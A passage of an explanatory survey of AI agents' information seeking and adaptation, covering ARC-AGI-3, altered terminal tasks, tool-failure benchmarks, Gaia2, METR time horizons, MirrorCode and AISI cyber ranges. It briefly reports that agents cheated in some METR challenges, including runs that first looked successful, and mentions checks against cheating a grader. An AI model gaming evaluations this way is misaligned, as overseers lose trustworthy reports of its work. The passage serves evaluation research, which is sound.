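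The agents don't seem to have ignored the solutions out of honesty. Engländer and colleagues had GLM-4.7 classify the agents' written reasoning in runs where an agent saw the solution but didn't use it. It found no case in which an agent avoided the solution because it suspected a trap, and the reasoning usually didn't mention the solution. Written reasoning may be incomplete, but there is other evidence against deliberate avoidance. When gpt-oss-120b reasoned for longer on Terminal-Bench, its chance of using a solution it had seen rose from 18% to 46%. Agents also solved considerably more tasks when the experimenters put the solution in the prompt, so they were able to use it.

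This complicates the idea of a belief state, which assumes that an agent takes in everything it observes. By that definition, an agent that has displayed the documentation has ruled out every world in which the command doesn't exist, but these agents acted as though they hadn't seen it. Ignoring a solution doesn't always mean failing the task, however. Unlike an agent at the two doors, which needs the window, an agent repairing software can do the job without the planted file, and gpt-oss-120b solved between 40% and 46% of the original tasks that way.

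Giving agents a file editor as well as the command line raised their success rates but made them less likely to use a solution they had seen. Telling agents to explore before starting improved results even on the unmodified benchmarks, by about 2.6 points on average. Engländer and colleagues also tried three kinds of additional training to make agents notice such information, but none worked.

Agents have also ignored evidence in scientific work, where they need it. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* describes a study of 619 reasoning tasks, such as identifying the chemicals in an unknown solution by running real or simulated tests. The agents ignored evidence at least once in 68% of the tasks, and used contradictory evidence to change their output only 26% of the time.

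### Games without instructions

The hardest small worlds hide the rules and the goal as well. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of 135 turn-based games. A player sees the board but must experiment to learn what each action does and what counts as winning. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people solved all the games without instructions, while every leading model scored below 1%.

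The score depends on how many actions a player takes, so a score of 60% doesn't mean that a model solved 60% of the games. At launch, the reference was the second-best of ten people playing a game for the first time. If that person finishes a level in 10 actions and a model needs 100, the model gets (10/100)², or 1%, for the level. A model that tries everything therefore scores close to zero.

Scores rose very quickly. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* covers the July results, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* covers those from September. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports a perfect score for December. Part of the rise depends on what a model can carry from one step to the next. ARC Prize's standard scaffold keeps only the notes a model chooses to write for itself. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*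 explains that OpenAI ran the same games with a setup that also keeps the model's reasoning and summarises older material when it gets too long. ARC Prize has since adopted a similar setup alongside its own.

| Date | Model | Kept between steps | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Standard | 0.37% | The Decoder |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% | The Decoder |
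| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% | The Decoder |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Reasoning as well | 38.3% | The Decoder |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Notes only | 62.7% | ARC Prize |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Reasoning as well | 99.9% | ARC Prize |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Reasoning as well | 100% | Faisal |

The two September rows are the best evidence in any of these experiments that tracking can be the weak point. Both use the same model and games, but the score is 37 points higher when the model keeps its earlier reasoning. More thinking at each step doesn't make up for losing that reasoning. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with its reasoning effort set to "none" but its history intact, far higher than its score at maximum effort with only its notes.

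GPT-6 Astra also gathers information efficiently. When its reasoning was kept, it used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It took notes on positions, rules and unfinished plans in a compact algebraic shorthand it had made up for the games.

It is less clear how far this skill extends beyond games of this type. At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game it knew with a hand-written scaffold, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Claude Opus 5 came out after the format was public, and The Decoder points out that Anthropic could have trained it on similar puzzles. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor than it had on ARC-AGI-3. In one game with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before its first move, which suggests it recognised them rather than discovered them.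 In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below the older Opus 4.8. There are no Witness results here for GPT-6 Astra, which is much stronger.

### From small worlds to open ones

Small worlds help show which component fails, because the experimenter can supply the missing fact and run the task again. When Huang and colleagues' agents wrote their own plans from a complete map, they solved 98% to 100% of the navigation problems on the first attempt, so their failures with a hidden map came from the missing connections, not from difficulty finding a route. In Fang and Ke's task with several stacks of blocks, by contrast, no method solved more than half of the problems even with a known inventory, so looking at the inventory first could not have been enough. Testers can seldom make this comparison in an office, because nobody has a list of everything the agent should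 have found out.

A diagnosis of one model may not apply to the next. The results on information seeking and the tiger problem came from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are much weaker than GPT-6 Astra, and Engländer and colleagues didn't test the strongest models either. The ARC-AGI-3 scores show that the best models of late 2026 can gather hidden facts, keep track of them and use them in an unfamiliar game.

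These worlds can't show how the same agents would do in a large, open environment. The coin was never more than six moves away, and it was harder to find when it was farther away. Conservative agents needed 3.1 calls when it was two moves away and 6.6 when it was five or six, while aggressive agents without statistics went from 1.9 failed attempts to 4.2. ARC Prize points out that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. A player can also find out everything it needs from a short list of actions, and it loses only points if it tries the wrong one.

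## Experiments that change the environment of a familiar task

An agent that repairs programs or manages a calendar assumes many things nobody has told it, for example that a folder will accept new files or that a search will find every matching word. These assumptions are nearly always true, so an agent can do a task very well without ever checking them. Similarly, an agent choosing between the two doors can rely on memory until someone moves the treasure.

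In a *matched pair*, the agent attempts the same task in two environments that differ in one hidden condition the usual strategy relies on. The tester changes this condition deliberately, keeps the instruction and the grader (the program that decides whether the agent succeeded) the same, and compares the success rates. Two environments are necessary because success in only one can't establish ability.

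A good change is hard to choose because it has to break the agent's usual strategy but leave another one that the agent can discover by acting. If the usual strategy doesn't depend on the changed condition, the success rate will stay the same and the tester will learn nothing. If the change makes the task impossible, every agent will fail.

### Finding an assumption and breaking it

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, automated the search for such changes. Their tasks take place in a computer terminal, where the agent types commands and reads the output. Their program is called AGNI, short for Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection, and it starts from successful runs because these reveal what a working strategy relies on. The language model GPT-5.5 does all the work that needs judgement:

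1. GPT-5.5 attempts the original task eight times. AGNI keeps the task if at least one attempt succeeds.
2. GPT-5.5 reads these attempts and a reference solution, and lists the assumptions behind them. An assumption may concern what the agent will observe, which tools it can use, what it has permission to do, or how the computer will respond.
3. For each relevant kind of assumption, GPT-5.5 proposes five changes that would make one false.
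4. GPT-5.5 builds the altered environment and writes a new reference solution for it. AGNI keeps the altered task only if the new solution passes and the old one fails.
5. GPT-5.5 attempts the altered task eight times with no hint of the change. At least one attempt must succeed, every success must involve real adaptation, and no attempt may cheat the grader.

Singh and colleagues chose 345 pairs from the remaining tasks for testing. Of these, 140 came from a collection called Endless Terminals, 118 from TB-Lite and 87 from Terminal-Bench 2.

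The assumptions come from GPT-5.5's runs, so another model might use a strategy that the change doesn't affect, but this rarely happened. Agents used the altered part of the environment in 91% to 99% of their runs on altered tasks, depending on the model and collection, and at most 2.7% of successful runs avoided it.

### What the changes look like

One task is to count how many lines in some log files contain each of the words ERROR, WARNING and INFO. In the altered version, the files store the same text in an encoding that puts a zero byte between the letters, so an ordinary search finds none of the words. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini treated the zero counts as suspect, inspected the raw bytes, decoded the files and reported the correct counts of 4, 3 and 8. In another run, the larger GPT-5.5 also treated the zero counts as suspect, but it repeated the same kind of search and reported that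 the words weren't there.

Another task is to build a login service. The altered environment contains a setting that overrides the service's database configuration, so the program builds without errors but crashes when it starts. One GPT-5.5 run launched the program, read the error and fixed the configuration. Another confirmed that the finished file existed and stopped. It had no evidence of a problem because it never launched the program, the sensing action that would have revealed the crash.

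These are plausible accidents. Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 rate how likely each of the 345 changes was to occur in practice. It gave 72% of them a 4 or 5 on a five-point scale and rated 10 as technically possible but contrived. These ratings are weak evidence because GPT-5.5 also invented the changes, but real computers do have files in unexpected encodings and settings that override each other.

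### Three measures

Singh and colleagues also ran a third version of each task, in which the instruction describes the change but gives no advice on how to deal with it. They compare the pass@1 scores for the three versions:

- **Adaptation gap** = original score − altered score
- **Disclosure gain** = disclosed score − altered score
- **Recovery fraction** = disclosure gain ÷ adaptation gap

On the Endless Terminals tasks, GPT-5.4-mini solved 94.5% of the originals and 61.9% of the altered versions, an adaptation gap of 32.6 percentage points. Disclosure, which means telling the model what had changed, recovered an average of 71.7% of the gap across the seven models in the study. If it recovered the same share for GPT-5.4-mini, the disclosure gain would be about 23.4 points and the model would solve about 85.3% of the altered tasks.

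The recovery fraction ranged from 59.2% to 82.1%. The rest of the gap remains after disclosure because some tasks are harder in the altered environment even for an agent that knows about the change. The recovered part can't all be attributed to the agent's failure to look, because disclosure also tells the agent which of the many facts about its computer matters.

### How much success falls

On Endless Terminals, the seven models solved 84.1% of the original tasks on average, but only 53.4% of the altered ones. For TB-Lite the two averages were 63.6% and 37.6%, and for Terminal-Bench 2 they were 56.2% and 39.8%. Every model did worse on the altered tasks in every collection. These are the results for Endless Terminals:

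| Model | Original | Altered | Adaptation gap (points) | Gap as a share of original score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 22.5 | 23% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 32.6 | 34% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.0 | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 15.1 | 17% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 49.2 | 63% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 36.4 | 51% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 40.9 | 63% |

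The models rank differently on the original and altered tasks. GPT-5.4-mini beats Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the originals but trails both by more than 12 points on the altered versions. GPT-OSS-120B leads Grok-4.20 by about 7 points on the originals but trails it by 6 on the altered versions. Someone who chose a model by its score on the original tasks could therefore pick the one that performs worse when the environment behaves unexpectedly.

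The gap alone can mislead, because a model's score cannot fall far if it solves few of the original tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2, DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell 12.0 points, from 66.0% to 54.0%. Mistral-Large-3 fell by a similar amount, 14.3 points, but from 21.1% to 6.9%, so it lost about two-thirds of its successes. Singh and colleagues therefore recommend reading the gap alongside both scores.

More reasoning before each command often helped. On altered Endless Terminals tasks, GPT-5.4-mini solved 41.5% at low reasoning effort and 61.9% at high effort, and the gap between its scores on the original and altered tasks shrank from 44.0 to 32.6 points. GPT-OSS-120B improved from 22.2% to 35.3%, but its gap hardly narrowed because it also did better on the original tasks. Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort, solving 74.7%, and dropped to 70.8% at high effort.

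### From noticing a change to doing something about it

To find out where agents go wrong, Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label each step of the runs on altered Endless Terminals tasks. An agent *recognises* a change when it treats some evidence of it as unexpected, *diagnoses* the change when it identifies what is different, and *revises* its strategy when a new approach gets past the obstacle. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 make a useful comparison:

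| Share of runs on altered tasks in which the agent … | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| recognised the change | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| diagnosed it | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| revised its strategy | 77.5% | 47.1% |
| repeated a failed approach at least once | 9.8% | 40.7% |
| solved the task | 74.5% | 35.5% |

GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognise changes equally often, so recognition can't explain why GPT-5.5 solves twice as many tasks. Grok-4.20 often recognises that something is wrong and then tries the same thing again.

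GPT-5.5, by contrast, seems to have more trouble recognising a change than getting past it. It nearly always gets past a change once it recognises one. But it fails about a quarter of its runs, and in about a fifth of its runs it never recognises a change. Most of its failures are therefore probably like the login service case, where the agent didn't run the check that would have exposed the problem. Singh and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, and it depends on labels that GPT-5.5 gave to its own runs.

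Agents also succeed more often when they understand what went wrong. Grok-4.20 solved the task 64% of the time when it diagnosed the problem and then revised its strategy, compared with 20% when it found a way past the obstacle without a diagnosis. Every model showed the same pattern, though this may be because some changes to the environment are easier both to diagnose and to overcome.

An agent can also stop too soon. One task asks for exactly three files, one for each software release in a table. The altered table repeats its header row halfway down, so a simple script treats the repeated header as a release and creates a fourth file. Two runs of GPT-OSS-120B reported four files. In one, the model read the table, found the extra header and started again. In the other, it attributed the extra file to a blank line, tried to delete a file that didn't exist, saw that four files remained and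 declared the task complete. When a task was altered, the weaker models used less than one extra turn on average, while GPT-5.5, Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash used between 1.4 and 2.2.

### What the size of the gap depends on

AGNI excludes every change that leaves the old reference solution working. Singh and colleagues also deliberately mixed changes that cause small, medium and large drops in success. The gap therefore measures how agents cope when an update breaks something they rely on. Most updates break nothing an agent relies on, so a 30-point gap doesn't mean that an ordinary software update would cause 30% of an agent's jobs to fail.

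The selection also favours GPT-5.5, because every altered task in the test is one that GPT-5.5 solved at least once while AGNI was building it. Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash had no such advantage and still matched its score on the altered Endless Terminals tasks. The test leaves out changes that GPT-5.5 could never handle, so the study can't show how agents would cope with them.

Singh and colleagues describe what they measured as "a bounded form of adaptation". Each altered task contains one deliberate change, so the results don't show that an agent could handle several changes at once, very long tasks or open-ended use. They also acknowledge that using a language model to build and judge the tasks may introduce biases that their checks miss.

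### Tools that fail openly and tools that fail silently

Other researchers disrupt a task while the agent is working on it. *CostBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives agents travel-planning tasks in which every tool has a price and the aim is to reach the answer as cheaply as possible. Some tools combine several steps and may cost more or less than the separate steps, so the agent has to compare routes. An agent scores an *exact match* when it makes precisely the cheapest sequence of tool calls. The disrupted and undisturbed tests start with the same prices, so their results can be compared.

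Without disruptions, GPT-5 found the cheapest sequence in 95.5% of five-step tasks and 74.8% of eight-step tasks. Liu, Qian and colleagues then introduced four kinds of disruption. They told the agent when a tool became unavailable or the user's preferences changed, but not when prices changed or some of the combined tools disappeared.

Unannounced price changes hurt performance most, lowering GPT-5's exact-match rate by around 20 points and Gemini-2.5-Pro's by almost 40. The loss of a tool lowered each model's rate by roughly 5 to 10 points. In the hardest test with changing prices, GPT-5 found the cheapest sequence only 34.9% of the time. Yet the loss of a tool changed the best sequence more than a price change did. Liu, Qian and colleagues infer that price changes are harder because the agent has to detect them before it can plan again.

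The lack of warning can't be the whole explanation, because removing combined tools without warning had little consistent effect. The removal left fewer routes to compare, which may have made the tasks easier. An exact match is also a much stricter standard than completing the task. GPT-5 gave the right answer in 91.6% of the undisturbed eight-step tasks, so a low exact-match rate may mean that an agent overspent rather than that it failed to plan the trip.

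*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a later study with the same lead author, tested the effect of silence more directly. Its 327 tasks take place in a simulated retail business with 1,665 tools. An agent can't see the full list, so it has to search for tools that turn the information it has into the information it needs. Each task takes at least five tool calls. The disrupted version replaces some of the useful tools with faulty ones but always leaves at least one working route to the answer.

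A faulty tool may return an error message, silently return a wrong value (such as "tuna" instead of the status of a refund), or do something related to but different from what the agent needs. When Liu, Lin and colleagues kept the faulty tools in the same places and varied only how they failed, silent wrong values reduced success the most for every model they compared.

Agents never passed an error message to another tool as if it were data. But they reused the false value after 42.2% of silent failures, and GPT-5.4 did so after 55.9%. Each later step may then look correct even though it relies on a false value. In terms of belief states, the agent has ruled out the actual state of the world and is planning for the states it still considers possible.

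GPT-5.4 solved 51.9% of the tasks without extra faults, about 30% when only one route remained, and 11.4% when that route was the longest one. The last figure combines two difficulties, because the agent has to abandon its first route and then complete a longer one. Success also fell as routes got longer when Liu, Lin and colleagues added no faults.

### Events that arrive while the agent works

Unlike in the terminal tasks, the environment in Gaia2, a benchmark from Meta, keeps changing while the agent thinks. *ARE* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, describes a simulated smartphone with 12 apps and a clock that runs continuously. Messages arrive, friends change their minds and cab rides are cancelled. The agent may learn of an event from a notification or by checking the apps.

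In one example, a user asks the agent to forward a password as soon as the user's mother sends it. The agent had asked for the password in a chat app and looks there for the reply, but the mother answers by email. Conference slides on *Gaia2* describe a harder case in which the agent schedules two calls and must update the calendar if anyone reschedules. One person cancels, and the other moves their call to a time that conflicts with the cancelled call unless the agent has already deleted that call from the calendar.

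These instructions often say what might change and what the agent should do about it. The agent therefore receives much of a contingent plan in advance, unlike in AGNI, and mainly has to notice which branch applies and carry it out. Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026), in *Gaia2*, report that this was still difficult for models from 2025:

| Model | Long series of actions | Adapting to replies and cancellations | Deadlines | Random errors and distractions | Overall |
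|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 69.2% | 40.4% | 0.0% | 35.4% | 42.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet with extended reasoning | 62.1% | 42.1% | 8.5% | 31.2% | 37.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2% | 17.5% | 7.3% | 20.4% | 25.8% |

The overall score also covers search, ambiguous requests and work with other agents. Froger and colleagues report that an average human annotator can solve every task, though more slowly than the models.

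Most of these columns aren't matched pairs, because their tasks differ. The 29-point difference between GPT-5's scores for long series of actions and for adaptation could partly reflect harder tasks. The deadline tasks allow a matched comparison, because Froger and colleagues reran them with the clock stopped while the model generated text. GPT-5's score rose from 0.0% to 34.4%, so it could work out what to do in about a third of the tasks but had been too slow to meet the deadlines. Claude 4 Sonnet's score without extended reasoning rose from 8.1% to 26.7%.

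Gaia2's grader compares the agent's actions that change something, such as sending an email, with a list that a person wrote. It doesn't check how the agent looks for information, so an agent that senses in an unexpected way isn't penalised. On 450 runs that people also graded, its verdicts matched theirs 98% of the time. But it accepts only one set of changes as correct, so an agent that sends the right message through the wrong messaging app fails.

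The published scores predate the models of late 2026 and don't show how well those models would do. Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* ranks GPT-5 first with 42.1% and has no submissions after September 2025. Wizwand's *General AI Assistant tasks on GAIA 2*, a page that collects results from elsewhere, lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 43.7% in December 2025.

### Where the studies agree

| Study | What changes | How the agent can find out | What counts as success |
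|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | One condition of the computer, before the start | Errors, odd results or its own checks | The original grader passes |
| Liu, Qian and colleagues | Prices, tools or preferences, during the task | A message in some cases, otherwise the current tools and prices | The cheapest sequence of calls |
| Liu, Lin and colleagues | Tools on some routes to the answer | An error, a wrong value or the tool's description | The right answer |
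| Froger and colleagues | Messages, bookings and other events, during the task | Notifications or checking the apps | The right set of changes |

The clearest finding across these experiments is that agents cope much better with a change when they get some signal of it. Telling agents about the change closed most of the gap in the terminal tasks, silent faults did more harm than error messages in the retail tasks, and unannounced price changes did more harm than the announced loss of a tool in the travel tasks. Since the researchers used different tasks and mostly different models, one badly designed benchmark is unlikely to have produced this result.

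Across the studies, agents also often had the information they needed and didn't use it, as in the small-world experiments with planted solutions. In the undisturbed tasks of Liu, Lin and colleagues, agents that went on to fail made 78.0% of their unhelpful tool calls after finding a tool that would have helped. They tended to pick one they had found recently instead. Similarly, Grok-4.20 repeated what it had been doing in the terminal, even though the evidence of a change was on the screen.

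Making agents explore or reason more helps only sometimes. Liu, Lin and colleagues told agents in the retail tasks to keep exploring when they were about to stop with a wrong answer, up to five times per task, but most models improved by less than five points. Higher reasoning effort helped GPT-5.4-mini a lot in the terminal. In Gaia2's deadline tasks, however, GPT-5 scored 5.2% at minimal effort and 0.0% at high effort, because the extra thinking used up the time.

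Models fail in different ways. In the undisturbed retail tasks, GPT-5.4 gave up in 77.3% of its failures, although it had been told that every task had a solution. Gemini-3.5-Flash kept searching without making progress in 90.8% of its failures, while Llama-3.3-70B gave an unsupported answer in 81.7%. Users may find a wrong answer harder to notice than an agent giving up.

None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra, which did so well on unfamiliar games, so the current gaps may be much smaller.

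### Training agents to adapt

Agents whose assumptions seldom fail in training have little reason to learn to check them. Singh and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B, a small model with published parameters. They trained it with GRPO, which has the model attempt each task several times and reinforces the attempts that do better than the others. Every version of the training used 8,000 tasks, so a model that saw altered tasks didn't get more practice. None of the test tasks appeared in training.

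| Training of Qwen3-8B | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Adaptation gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the published model | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 |
| GRPO, original tasks only | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 |
| GRPO, half the tasks altered, no pairs | 56.2% | 27.6% | 28.6 |
| GRPO, both versions of each task | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 |
| ECHO, original tasks only | 68.7% | 26.3% | 42.4 |

Ordinary GRPO training improved the model on both kinds of task but widened the gap between them, because most of the improvement was on the originals. When half the training tasks were altered ones, success on new altered tasks rose from 11.1% to 27.6%, with almost no loss on the originals. Training on both versions of the same tasks raised success on altered tasks slightly further. The pattern was similar for a larger model, Qwen3-14B, which succeeded on 24.6% of altered tasks after ordinary training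 and 35.5% after training on both versions.

The bottom row of the table complicates the case for training on altered tasks. ECHO is a variant that also trains the model to predict what the terminal will display. It scored 26.3% on altered tasks without training on any, nearly as high as GRPO scored after training on them. An agent that expects a particular output may be better at noticing a different one, though Singh and colleagues didn't test this explanation. They also don't report results for ECHO trained on altered tasks.

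The improvement may be partly specific to the kinds of change AGNI makes, because AGNI produced the altered tasks for both training and testing. On altered tasks from TB-Lite, a separate and harder collection, training on pairs raised the score only from 2.7% to 5.0%. Singh and colleagues note that computing costs limited them to a few models and training settings.

They also required the agent to label the purpose of each command as execute, inspect, diagnose, revise or verify before running it. Adding this requirement to the instructions of the model trained on pairs raised its success on altered tasks from 29.5% to 32.6%. Training a model with the requirement from the beginning raised success to 37.9% on altered tasks and 64.3% on the originals.

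Rewarding the labelled behaviour directly was much less useful. One scheme gave the agent extra reward for trying new fixes after it labelled a step as diagnosis or revision. After a failed command, the agent used one of these labels within two steps 88.2% of the time, up from 31.5%. But the share of its commands that failed rose from 17.0% to 41.2%, and it solved only 25.1% of the altered tasks, fewer than the model trained on pairs without labels did.

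## Dangerous-capability evaluations of AI agents

Evaluators test agents for hazardous abilities by giving them tasks that resemble part of a harmful act, or that take a skilled person a long time, and counting how often the agents succeed. They rarely set out to measure sensing. To judge whether success required an agent to find things out, it helps to ask whether the task hides a fact that decides whether the agent succeeds, whether what the agent discovers changes what it should do next, and whether the environment reacts while the agent works.

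The second question matters because a fixed plan can solve some tasks in which facts are hidden from the agent. For example, an agent can dunk both packages without knowing which one holds the bomb. The third matters because an opponent can change the facts and may not let the agent look again, whereas in a world that doesn't change, the agent can look as often as it likes and what it learns remains true.

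### How long a task an agent can finish

METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous autonomy in AI systems, measures agents by how long people need to do the same tasks. Kwa, West and colleagues timed skilled professionals and tested models on the same work in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Of the 170 tasks in their suite, 97 come from HCAST, a collection covering software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, with tasks that take people from one minute to 30 hours. Another seven are eight-hour research problems from RE-Bench, and the other 66 are single steps that take a person a few seconds.

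For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve that relates its chance of success to the length of the task:

**p = σ(β × (log h − log t))**

Here t is the time people take, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 50%, so a model succeeds half the time when t equals h, its *50% time horizon*. OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons. If o3's was five times shorter, the curve gives it an 80% chance of completing a 22-minute task and a 20% chance of completing a nine-hour one. Between 2019 and 2025, the 50% horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months.

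This formula does not account for hidden facts. An hour-long task made up of sixty familiar one-minute steps has the same t as a task that depends on a single fact that takes an hour to find. Many of the longer tasks do involve hidden facts, such as the location of a bug. However, the environments seldom change unless the agent changes them, no task involves another autonomous agent, and very few tasks penalize a single mistake.

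Agents can therefore guess first with little risk, and Kwa and colleagues found that they usually did. In one task, the agent had to use an unfamiliar software interface, and the instructions pointed to a file that documented it. Even agents that succeeded typically began by guessing commands and opened the file only after an error. In another task, the agent had to read a file in an unknown encoding. The best models tried one encoding after another, and none ran the standard command that would have identified it.

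Guessing is a reasonable sensing action when errors are informative and harmless, but it would be disastrous with a safe that locks permanently after one wrong attempt. Two of the hardest tasks for their length required the agent to work out a hidden function when every probe carried a penalty, so it had to choose its observations carefully.

### What "messiness" adds

Kwa and colleagues also rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, features they expected to make real work harder than a benchmark. One factor is whether the task requires information the agent couldn't be expected to know in advance. Others are whether the environment changes even if the agent does nothing, whether an opponent exploits the agent's weaknesses, and whether an early mistake could do permanent damage.

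None of the factors measures whether the information changes the right next step. An agent that must look up a number and copy it into a report gets the same mark for information seeking as one that needs the number to choose between two actions.

A task's messiness score is the number of factors, out of 16, that apply to it. Tasks averaged 3.2 and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. On HCAST tasks, each extra point was associated with a success rate about 8% lower than expected from the task's length. Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation in success that length did not.

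The score adds up all the factors, so this result doesn't isolate the contribution of information seeking. Kwa and colleagues also chose factors they thought mattered for the models of the time, so the relationship may be weaker for later models. Models improved on messy tasks too, with success on tasks shorter than an hour rising by about 40 percentage points in both the messier and the tidier half of the suite between January 2023 and May 2025.

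Making a task messier can help an agent. In one HCAST task, the agent searches a folder of documents to answer a question about "the AR report". Kwa and colleagues replaced the folder names with random numbers, gave the files meaningless names and stopped telling the agent which report to look for. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. o1 searched more widely when it wasn't given the report's name. In the original version, it often searched for the exact words "AR report", found nothing because the document was called the "ARA report", and guessed.

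Some of the difference may be luck, since there were only about a hundred runs. Still, in the transcripts, a misleading clue seemed to do more harm than no clue, much as false values from a tool did more harm than error messages in the retail tasks. A tester therefore can't assume that hiding more information from an agent always makes a task harder.

### Rebuilding a program without its source code

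*MirrorCode*, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR, depends much more on discovery. The agent must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code or using the internet. It has command-line access to the original, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). The agent's version must give exactly the same output as the original on a set of tests, including some the agent has never seen. The 25 target programs include file utilities, interpreters and biology tools.

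The agent doesn't know how the original program responds to each possible input, and running the program is a sensing action. The code the agent should write depends on what it sees, so the task meets the first two conditions. But the agent's actions don't change how the program behaves. The same input gives the same output however often the agent tries it, and a wrong guess does no harm. The agent can also keep comparing its version with the original and correcting it. This removes a difficulty that Kwa and colleagues saw in many other tasks, where models without clear feedback couldn't tell whether their solution was right.

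The agent still has to decide what to try, because nobody can test every input. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours at a cost of $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need two to 17 weeks. The best rebuilt versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. They failed on an unusual case of a rarely used command, which one would expect an agent that learns by sampling to get wrong.

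The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 led at launch with 56%. Every model failed on the most complex programs. According to Import AI, leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. These results rely on unusually large budgets. One run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600, while an attempt on many coding benchmarks costs no more than $10.

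Memorisation may have helped the models, because the target programs are open source and their code could have been in the training data. Epoch AI found that models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on some they had apparently memorised. It concludes that memorisation may contribute to the results but doesn't dominate them.

Agents do better on MirrorCode than on METR's own suite. METR has suggested that this is because MirrorCode gives them a precise specification to check their work against, or because AI companies already train models on similar tasks. If the first explanation is right, agents should also do well on unfamiliar kinds of task where they can check their work quickly and without penalty, but if the second is right, they may not.

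### Open-ended challenges

In May 2026, METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, which assessed the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the findings on capabilities. The evidence included six benchmarks, information from the companies about how they use agents, and eight open-ended challenges. The challenges ranged from breaking into METR's computer systems to working out how to imitate sunlight.

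When progress was easy to verify, as in rebuilding or speeding up software, agents completed projects that would take experts days or weeks. They did significantly worse on challenges that required strategic judgement or modelling adversaries.

An adversary makes all three questions harder to avoid. The agent's best move depends on the adversary's intentions, which are hidden and may change once the agent moves. The agent also may not find out that a strategic decision was wrong until much later, so it can't correct itself by trial and error as it can in MirrorCode. Either the hidden intentions or the slow feedback could explain the weaker results, and eight very different challenges are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

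High scores on long tasks also need checking, because METR found that agents cheated in some of its challenges and evaluations, including in runs that at first looked successful.

### Cyber ranges

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models, often before their release. In each of its simpler cybersecurity tests, an agent has to find and exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained system. Its *cyber ranges* are simulated networks of many machines, where the agent has to carry out a series of steps.

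An early range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The agent starts with access to the network but must discover its layout and weaknesses, and what it finds on one machine affects where it can go next. Experts planted the weaknesses in a sequence, so at least one route existed. No defenders were active, and actions that would set off an alarm carried no penalty.

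AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports results for The Last Ones and a second range, Cooling Tower. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports results for a much harder range. Zero Energy simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research, with stronger security and no deliberately planted route. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of runs.

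| Range | Defences | Model | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Weak security, no active defenders | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Weak security, no active defenders | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | No active defenders | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Strong security, automated protection only | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | Strong security, automated protection only | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
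| Zero Energy | Strong security, automated protection only | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

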